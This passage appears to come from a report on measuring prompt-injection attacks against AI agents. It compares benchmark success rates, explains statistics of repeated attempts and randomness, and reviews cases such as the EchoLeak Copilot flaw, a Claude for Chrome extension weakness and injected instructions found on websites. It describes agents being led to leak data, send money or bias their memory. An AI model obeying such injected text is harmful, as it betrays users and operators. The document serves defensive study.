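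Hijacking rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's newer computer-use test also has 14 scenarios, so the percentages probably count scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the newer test, Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of the 14 scenarios, with two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. This looks like progress, although the attacker may have changed between the two tests.

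#### The same model on two versions of a benchmark

The same model can score differently on two versions of a benchmark, even when each uses a fixed list of attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0% after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8% on a newer version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. These additions would be enough to explain the rise if they were harder.

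Anthropic also now requires outside testers to leave its general blocking classifiers switched on. These programs look for dangerous content in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and when one flags something, an older model may answer in place of the one being tested. Opus 5 took the second test with the classifiers on, so its score partly reflects the older model's answers. The published figures don't separate the effect of the new attacks from the effect of this substitution.

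Setup mistakes can matter just as much. Gray Swan found that several earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. With the setting corrected, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.30% of attempts without thinking, twice its rate with thinking.

### Testing a model and testing a product

A model-only test measures how often the language model follows an injected instruction. A whole-product test also includes the software around the model, such as filters that inspect incoming text, checks on the agent's actions and requests for the user's approval. If the model proposes a harmful tool call and the product blocks it, the attack counts as failed in a whole-product test.

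Anthropic's browser test has 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and the agent always encounters the attack. Without special defences, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of the 1,100 attempts, or 2.64%. None succeeded once Anthropic turned on its "auto mode", which combines a detector of injected instructions with a second check on the agent's tool calls. The detector is always on in the product, so the 2.64% is useful to developers assessing the model but overstates the risk to the product's users.

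The zero, however, applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Professional red-teamers developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them against the newer models, so the red-teamers had no chance to revise them to get past auto mode. The coding results show how much revision could matter. The detector lowered the stronger Shade attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38.

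Substituting an older model makes the two kinds of test harder to tell apart. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 passed about 64% of requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The 56.87% therefore reflects what a user of this service would get, but is a poor measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance. The results don't show that Fable 5.1 resists every attack, because the classifiers decide which requests it answers and may have let through the less dangerous attacks.

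### A test on a live machine

Most of these tests use simulated tools. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) instead gave real tools to OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They ran it on a virtual machine with a browser, local files, a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance, and working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. A hijacked agent could actually send an email or transfer money, but only to destinations the researchers controlled.

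The researchers built 169 test cases covering seven places where hostile text could arrive and five attacker goals, such as stealing protected information or weakening security settings. They counted an attack as successful if the hostile text had influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was met. A language model judged this, and the researchers also inspected sent emails, transaction records or changed settings when the goal should have left a trace. Unlike Gray Swan, they counted attacks as successful even if the agent did not hide what it had done.

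The researchers tested five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% (18 of 169 cases) to 29.6% (50 cases). These rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. In 15 cases, a stranger in a group chat asked the agent directly for something harmful, and this worked on every model. If all 15 succeeded, the most resistant model failed in 3 of the other 154 cases, or about 2%, and the most vulnerable failed in 35, or 23%.

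The failures in group chats may have more to do with OpenClaw than with the models. Zhao and colleagues point out that the software surrounding a model can pass it a chat message in a role reserved for instructions. The model would then have no reliable way to tell a stranger's request from its user's. The delivery agent would have the same problem if the courier company's software labelled every customer's note as a message from the depot manager. Testing the model alone would miss this failure, because the software mislabels the message before the model receives it.

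Attacks through links to code repositories also succeeded often, but there were only four such cases, too few for a useful rate. Emails, local files and web tutorials made up 150 of the 169 cases, and all three used the same ten types of attack text. The attacks were all prepared in advance, so although LivePI's environment is realistic, its attacker does not adapt.

### Which figures can be compared

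The table gives the main results. "Injection defences" means safeguards aimed specifically at injected instructions. Where a cell in the last two columns contains two values, the first is without these defences and the second is with them.

| Test and date | Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Injection defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated office | 1 | None added | 11% with known attacks, 81% with adapted ones |
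| Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Gray Swan competition, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tools, coding, computer use | Repeated, rate per attempt | None added | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan competition, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools, coding, computer use | Repeated, rate per attempt | None added | 8.5% |
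| LivePI, May 2026 | Five models | Live machine | 1 per case | None added | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Tools, coding, computer use | 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Tools, coding, computer use | 1, 10, 15 | Off | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Tools, coding, computer use | 1, 10, 15 | Off | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% |
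| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Tools, coding, computer use | 15 | As offered to the public | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Most other developers' models | Tools, coding, computer use | 15 | As offered to the public | 24% to 53% |
| Shade, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, older attacker | 200 per scenario, rate per attempt | Off / on | 9.26% / 2.05% |
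| Shade, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario, rate per attempt | Off / on | 56.87% / 12.80% |
| Shade, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Computer use | 200 per scenario, rate per attempt | Off / on | 0.07% / 0.07% |
| Anthropic browser test, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser | 10 per scenario, rate per attempt | Off / on | 2.64% / 0% |

The September rows for the Gray Swan benchmark can be compared with one another at the same number of attempts, allowing for differences in safeguards. The two competition rows can also be compared with each other, as can the rates with and without defences within a single test. The July benchmark row isn't comparable with the September ones, because both the attacks and the handling of blocked requests changed.

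Competition and benchmark rates aren't directly comparable, even for a single attempt. The competition rate includes contestants' abandoned drafts, which lower it, while the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 and the 0.4% for Opus 5 are therefore not evidence that the two models are about equally resistant.

Rates per attempt also aren't comparable with rates after fifteen or 200 attempts, since an attacker's chance of at least one success grows with every try. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is a rate after repeated attempts, while the 0.07% for Fable 5.1 is per attempt, so their ratio greatly exaggerates the improvement. At least one attack succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios for Opus 4.6 and 2 of 14 for Fable 5.1, if the older percentages do refer to 14 scenarios.

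## Why the same attack works in one trial and fails in the next

For an attack to do harm, the false input has to reach the model, the model has to act on it, and nothing afterwards may stop the action. Any of these steps can go differently from one trial to the next. The chance that the agent fails is their product:

P(failure) = P(input reaches the model) × P(model acts on it) × P(nothing stops the action)

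The second probability is calculated only from trials in which the model received the input, and the third only from trials in which the model also acted on it.

Suppose a customer types a command to change an address into a delivery note. The courier company's agent opens the note in 90% of runs, and when it does, it follows the command half the time. The company's check on address changes misses 40% of these attempts. The chance of a wrongly changed address in any one run is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

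Out of 100 such runs, the agent never opens the note in 10, reads the command but ignores it in 45, and follows it in 45. The check catches 27 of the runs where the agent follows the command and misses 18. Someone who looks only at where the parcels went sees 82 normal deliveries and can't tell that the agent obeyed a stranger in almost half of the runs.

Because the probabilities are conditional, the company can't multiply figures from separate tests. A check that catches 60% of crude address changes may catch a smaller share when it runs behind a cautious model, because only plausible changes get past the model.

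### Where in the task the input appears

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured the first two steps separately. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and had 20 office tasks, each designed to take three tool calls in sequence. Rashidi placed an injected instruction in the output of the first tool in one set of trials, the second tool in the next set, and so on up to a fifth. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a tool call containing the attacker's target, such as an email address.

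| Tool call carrying the instruction | Trials in which it reached the model | Successes | Success rate, all 20 trials | Success rate once it reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2nd | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3rd | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5th | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The agent often finished the task before it reached the later tools. When asked about the week's meetings, it read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that held the instruction. This accounts for most of the fall from 60% to 20%. The model may also have become less likely to follow the instruction as the task went on, but seven trials are too few to tell. None of the tasks needed a fourth or fifth call, so the zeros in the last two rows are not evidence about longer tasks.

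A model can therefore look resistant because it rarely encounters the injected text. No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same tasks, but in 9 of the 20 trials with the instruction in the first tool's output, the model called no tools at all, so it never saw the instruction. In a set of legal-work scenarios, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 30.9% for a 120-billion-parameter open model and 66.2% for GPT-5.2, and attributes the open model's lower rate to a limited context that made it miss the injected text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, reports a rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but cautions that the rate is low because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

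### Chance in the model's wording

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. The model then continues from that token, so if two runs differ in one word, such as the name of the tool an agent calls, everything after it can differ too.

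Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between runs on ordinary programming tasks with no attacker. They collected 60,000 runs in which agents repeatedly attempted the same 500 tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and produced different solutions. An agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, because each decision is another chance for two runs to diverge.

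Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City".

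The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, so whether an agent follows an injected instruction may depend on how busy the server is. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the processors also matter.

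The attacker's behavior can also vary between trials. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) used a language model to play a con artist who talks to the agent, and repeated six of its experiments three times with identical settings. The standard deviation of the attack success rate averaged 7.1 percentage points. The paper attributes all of this variation to the attacker's changing dialogue, although the agents' own replies could have varied too.

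### Retrieved passages and their order

A document search normally returns the same passages for the same question and collection. But users phrase questions differently, agents write their own search queries, and collections change. A new clean document can push a poisoned one down the list or off it. When Pereira and colleagues added a clean copy of the collection, the poisoned passage dropped about 1.7 places on average. A longer list of results let in more poison, and how much more depended on the search method and the question set.

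The order of documents in the prompt evidently can change whether an attack succeeds, but the evidence is mixed, and predicting the direction of the effect requires testing the particular system. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a poisoned document succeeded more often right next to the question than elsewhere in the prompt. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested a different attack in each of five positions and found no consistent trend. In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), an undefended system with 50 passages answered 51% of questions correctly when the poisoned passage ranked first, 28% when it ranked 25th and 8% when it ranked last. In another setup the figures were 45%, 61% and 61%, so accuracy was lowest when that passage ranked first.

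### How close the attacker's goal is to the user's

An injected instruction should be harder for the model to recognise when it resembles the user's task. GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs on INFUSE, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it often mistook them for necessary steps in the user's task. It still completed that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. In the legal-work scenarios of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacks that replaced an email's recipient succeeded in up to 88.2% of trials, while attempts to make the agent produce harmful messages or discriminatory profiles succeeded less often.

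This is only indirect evidence, since a swapped recipient is also less obviously harmful than a discriminatory profile. A proper test would keep the harm constant and vary only how close the action is to the agent's normal work. The Gray Swan competition didn't do this either, because all its harmful actions were close to that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* leaves varying this for future research.

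The software that connects the model to its tools also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same model and task, but in the coding products Claude Code and Codex CLI instead of a simpler program. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Part of the drop would probably have occurred even with the same software, because they had picked attacks that had already succeeded, and some of those successes must have been luck.

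### Conditions around a sensor

For cameras and LiDAR, physical conditions vary between trials instead of wording. In the road tests of LiDAR attacks, the distance to the pedestrian mattered far more than the car's speed. In the simulated attacks in *ATLAS*, the result depended on how many recent frames the attack had altered.

A printed marking also looks different depending on the angle and light. But when conditions stay fixed, the result may vary little. In the traffic-sign tests on commercial cars, every combination of car, sign and marking gave the same result in all three runs. Those tests don't show whether a different speed, rain or dusk would have changed the results.

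### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts follow the same formula as false traffic signs. If k independent attempts each have the same chance p of success, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who fools the delivery agent 18% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and an 86% chance in ten.

CAISI repeated the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times for each of five attacker goals. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts.

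This is a much smaller rise than the formula seems to predict. If p had been 0.57 for every goal, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached practically 100%. The goals must have differed sharply. As an invented example, suppose the five success rates were 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four are all close to 100% and the last is still 0%, so the average is 80%. Many other sets of rates would fit, but all of them must include cases in which the attack almost never works.

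#### What an average hides

Suppose two agents are each tested on ten tasks. The first fails 10% of the time on every task, while the second always fails on one task and never on the rest, so both have an attack success rate of 10%. After 25 attempts per task, the attacker has succeeded at least once on about 93% of the first agent's tasks, but still on only 10% of the second's. The second agent's developer can find the bad task in one round of testing and fix it, whereas the first agent's developer will see about one failure per round, usually on a different task each time.

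Real agents fall somewhere in between. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of programming tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% at least once in five attempts and under 1% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. Some tasks were reliably easy, some were nearly impossible, and on many others the result depended on luck.

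*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes mathematically what happens when models attempt problems repeatedly. For any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But the average success rate across a benchmark can improve much more slowly, following a power law, if enough problems have a near-zero chance of success on each attempt.

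The average success rate can even stay the same while the risk from repeated attempts grows. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama 2 chat models at various temperatures. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which can be enough for at least one success in 49 attempts.

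### Repeating an attack and changing it

Each time an attacker resends the same text, it has the same probability of succeeding. If that probability is zero for a given task, repetition won't help. Changing the text can change the probability. Rashidi worded the same injected instruction in four ways and ran 20 trials of each, which succeeded 5, 11, 12 and 15 times. Rashidi compared the other three wordings only with the one that scored 12 and found no significant difference. However, a gap as large as that between 5 and 15 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably did matter.

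Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could resubmit the same text or rewrite it, so the competition mixed repeated attempts with new ones. Afterwards, the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, but their successful texts had a success rate of at least half when rerun, which is far too high for luck alone. If 20 of 1,000 different texts succeeded and every text had a 2% chance, rerunning those 20 would probably produce no successes. If those 20 always worked and the others never did, all 20 would succeed again. Most of the contestants' texts had almost no chance, and a few had a good one. For a well-defended model, finding a better text seems to matter more than retrying a poor one.

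Repeating a request can still often work against a weaker model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, most specially designed attacks had success rates below 60% on this model with about as many attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies judged success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a temperature of 2.0, which an attacker can't set on someone else's agent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends judging a model on repeated samples at its normal temperature. Testing only at temperature zero would suppress the variation that a patient attacker exploits.

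### What a test can establish

When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all n trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in 20 trials, which gives an upper bound of 15%, or 16.1% by Rashidi's slightly different method. But Haiku used a tool in only 11 of those trials, so the upper bound on how often it would obey an instruction it had read is about 24%.

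Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Anthropic's browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios with auto mode on, and none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.27%. If all ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 110 trials, and the bound is closer to 2.7%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test.

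Even an agent that fails in 0.1% of encounters with hostile input has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent encounters (1 − 0.999^1000). If the failures cluster on a few tasks or texts, that chance is lower, but the agent fails repeatedly for users whose work involves those tasks or texts.

The two calculations can be combined to estimate how much testing a strong assurance requires. Suppose the courier company expects its agent to meet 1,000 hostile notes and wants at most a 5% chance of any failure. The attack's success rate must then be below about 0.005%, and the company would need nearly 60,000 independent trials without a failure to support that claim. Few published tests of a single agent are that large. Testing can find weaknesses and compare agents, but for rare failures, the company also has to limit the damage that one failure can do.

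Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Rashidi's 12 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate between 39% and 78%. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a two- or three-point improvement in a single benchmark run may be noise, so a defence that appears to lower the attack success rate by that much needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

### Investigating a failure that comes and goes

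Suppose the delivery agent has sent a parcel to the wrong address, and an engineer reruns the same order to find out why. If the attack works 18% of the time, the second run has an 82% chance of being normal. The engineer would need 16 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Testing a repair also takes repeated runs, because a single run would probably have been normal even without the repair.

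Repeating a run may not recreate the original conditions. The customer may have edited the note, the search may now return different passages, and nobody can restore the exact load on the server. Rashidi ran one task at temperature zero with two different limits on the number of turns. With a limit of five, the agent answered without calling any tools, so it never received the injected instruction. With a limit of three, it made three tool calls, received the instruction and ignored it. Rashidi attributes the difference to the randomness that remains at temperature zero, not to the limit. Both attacks failed, but only the second run is evidence that the model can resist the instruction.

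The engineer therefore needs a log of each run that records the full text the model received, the retrieved passages in order, each tool call and its result, the versions and settings of the model and the software, and any action that a check blocked. With this log, the engineer can tell which of the three steps went wrong and restart the agent just before it. Blocked actions are especially useful to record. In the example at the start of this section, the agent was hijacked without causing harm in 27 of 100 runs, and nobody would have noticed without a record of the blocked actions. Researchers need such logs too, because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a misleading success rate often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed ones.

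Once the context is saved, removing parts of it can identify the cause. Dahal and Xiong tested this on 92 false answers from a system with poisoned documents. They regenerated each answer without any of the injected passages, then with one injected passage at a time. In 91 of the 92 cases, at least one passage was enough to produce the false answer. An operator can use the same method to find which document to delete, provided they run each version several times, because a harmful passage may not produce the false answer in every run.

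Developers can also remove some of the randomness. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers to the Feynman question were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with the new calculations instead of 26. This makes an incident much easier to replay, but it doesn't make the agent safer. An attack text that works once will then work every time in the same context, and an attacker whose text fails can change a word and try again.

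## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Published accounts of "real-world" attacks on AI agents describe three kinds of event. In some, researchers successfully attack a product that people use, without harming anyone. In others, a security team finds hostile text on a public website but doesn't know whether any agent followed it. The third kind is an incident with confirmed harm, in which somebody deceived an agent in ordinary use and a person or company lost something as a result.

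### Demonstrations on products in use

#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could extract a company's confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, so the attack depended on retrieval, as a poisoned document does. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email.

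Aim Security, a startup, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried to fix it in April but discovered related problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11 under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the repair had taken unusually long, partly because this kind of flaw was new to Microsoft's teams.

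Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft made Copilot strip some links and images from outside content and added options to exclude outside messages from its input in certain contexts. With those messages excluded, Copilot may miss an email that contains the answer. These changes limit what Copilot reads and how data can leave, but they don't give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from data. Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires either added controls or a new design that separates the two more clearly.

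The subtitle of *EchoLeak* calls the flaw the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it affected a real product, not that it had a known victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The US government's cybersecurity agency also lists no exploitation in its entry for the flaw, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces. The agency's entry probably adds little independent evidence, because Microsoft is best placed to know what Copilot did on its servers.

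#### The demonstrations of July 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's stored memory. The browser assistant was Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model read and operate web pages. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension with access to Claude's website could start one of Claude's built-in tasks as if the user had requested it. Claude could then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar on someone else's behalf.

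This attack needs no injected text. Claude carries out an ordinary task but is wrong about who asked for it, like an agent that mistakes a customer's message for one from the depot manager.

Anthropic and the researchers disagreed about the repair. In May, Anthropic had restricted other extensions to a fixed set of tasks in response to an earlier flaw. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says that Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports within a day and then closed both as resolved. The researchers objected that Anthropic had limited what other extensions could request without changing which extensions could make requests. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the version current in mid-July and confirmed that the weakness remained unpatched as of July 14.

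By default, Claude for Chrome asks users to approve actions, so the danger was greatest for people who had switched approvals off. Hexnode (2026), a software vendor, wrote that public reporting had identified no real-world exploitation by July 16.

Constantin's description of the four demonstrations as one shared flaw fits Claude for Chrome poorly. In that extension, conventional code decides whether a click came from the user, and it can check this exactly. EchoLeak depended on a language model following instructions in an email, for which no exact check exists. A developer who treats the two as one problem might wait for better models instead of fixing the extension now.

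Earlier in July, Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reported that researchers could trick four of the seven AI browsers they tested into handing over personal data. This result counts vulnerable products and doesn't show how often an attack on any one of them would work. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated their false-metadata attacks on products in use, in their case three coding agents.

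### Attempts found in the wild

Between February and April 2026, four security teams published searches for real attack attempts. Microsoft examined links in emails, and the other three examined websites. *Fooling AI Agents* comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Sewani wrote *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* for the security company Forcepoint. Google searched a public archive of the web.

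| Source | Where the team looked | What it counted | Whether any attempt worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | Links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Effectiveness varied by assistant and over time; no success rate |
| Unit 42, March | Web pages in the company's security data | 12 described cases, plus shares by type | No confirmed success known against deployed ad checkers |
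| Sewani, April | Live websites | 10 pages with injected text | No agent named that obeyed |
| Google, April | Archived web pages, 2 to 3 billion per monthly snapshot | A 32% rise in malicious detections in three months | Not measured; most texts unsophisticated |

#### Injected text on websites

Google first searched the archive for phrases typical of injected instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious text, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles explaining prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks. Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts by site owners to influence how an AI assistant summarised their page or ranked their business. Some were meant to keep agents away, including one that directed them to a page that never finishes loading.

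A small number of the texts Google found were written to steal data, and several contained instructions for the agent to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to succeed, and it attributed most of the texts to individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no total, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The figure is evidence of growing interest, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter a malicious page.

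Unit 42 concludes that attackers are already using web-based injection in real attacks. Its best evidence is a page from December 2025 that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. It was evidently intended to make money, so it was probably not a prank. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in use.

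Across all of Unit 42's detections, the attackers' most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which attempts succeed. A page with instructions to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent would follow them.

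Sewani's ten examples include a page with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal and another that directs agents to a donation link. He writes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows, but his evidence shows only that the text was on the pages. He doesn't identify any agent that acted on it.

Even the attackers' intentions are uncertain. One page that Sewani classifies as an attempt to steal access keys also contains an instruction for AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the solution to a hacking puzzle. The page may have been written to stop contestants from cheating. Sewani suggests that similar wording on several sites is a sign of organised tools, but site owners could have copied a joke from one another. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell products that block such pages, which is a reason to separate their observations from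 their more alarming interpretations.

The page asking for $5,000 is also on Unit 42's list of sites, so adding up the two companies' cases would count it twice.

#### Links that influence an assistant's memory

The attempts Microsoft found came from real businesses, including a security company. These businesses put links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Publishers offered free tools for making such links and marketed the tools as a way to promote a website.

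The request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, not as outside content like an instruction on a web page, so marking outside content as untrusted would not stop it. A successful attempt could also bias recommendations in later conversations, after the user has forgotten the button.

Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not clicks, saved memories or changed recommendations. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Some attempts therefore probably worked at some point, but the count doesn't show how many. Microsoft's examples of possible damage are hypothetical, such as a small firm that invests its reserves in cryptocurrency on a biased assistant's advice.

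### Incidents with confirmed harm

To confirm harm, an investigator has to show that an agent in ordinary use received the false input, acted on it and caused a loss. The proof usually has to come from the company that runs the agent or from an authority with access to its records, because outsiders can't see what was in the agent's context.

None of the reports above documents such an incident. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers. The three web searches found hostile text on web pages but did not record what any agent did after reading it.

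Unit 42 also cites earlier cases, including job applicants who hid instructions in their CVs and researchers who reportedly hid requests for positive reviews in their papers. It describes real-world cases up to then as largely low-impact or anecdotal. Hidden text in a paper is good evidence that an author tried to influence an AI reviewer, but showing harm would require evidence that the text changed a decision.

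These sources don't show that nobody has been harmed, since none of the searches was designed to find victims. Nor does the lack of confirmed cases put an upper bound on the success rate, as a series of failed trials would, because nobody knows how many times agents in general use have encountered hostile input or what happened each time.

#### Vehicles and their sensors

Researchers staged the road tests of altered traffic signs and LiDAR spoofing, so those tests are not evidence of outsiders deliberately attacking the sensors of an autonomous vehicle in service.

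If a thorough search of crash investigations and operators' records found no sensor attacks, that would be reasonable evidence that such attacks rarely cause serious crashes, because a serious crash usually leads to an investigation. It would be much weaker evidence about attacks that only make a vehicle brake or stop for a while, since few people would investigate those.

It also would not show that the vehicles can resist an attack. Attackers may have had no motive, or may have found it easier to block the road. Investigators can also miss the cause, because a false light signal leaves no trace once the attacker switches it off. A sticker on a sign is easier to find, if somebody looks for it before removing or replacing the sign.

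### Why the record is incomplete

Companies can repair agents without their customers noticing. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and the public learned the details because Aim Security waited for the repair and then published them. If a company finds a similar flaw itself and fixes it the same way, outsiders may never learn of it. A quiet fix protects users quickly but leaves other developers unaware of a weakness their own products may share. Aim told Goldman that it hoped its publication would alert other developers.

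Vulnerability identifiers cover only part of the problem. A CVE identifier is a shared name for a flaw in a particular product. EchoLeak's record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot but has only a dash for the affected version, so a customer who got an odd answer in early 2025 can't use it to tell whether their copy was still vulnerable. A false policy page in one company's collection wouldn't get an identifier, because the fault is in the company's data, not in a shared product. Counting identifiers also wouldn't give the number of attacks, because an identifier records only that a flaw existed.

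The searches miss some kinds of attack. Google's archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login, and a search of public pages can't cover private emails, internal documents or order databases. Google and Forcepoint also began by searching for stock phrases, so they would overlook unusually worded instructions, false addresses and invented rules. The published record therefore probably overstates how common crude commands are relative to false facts.

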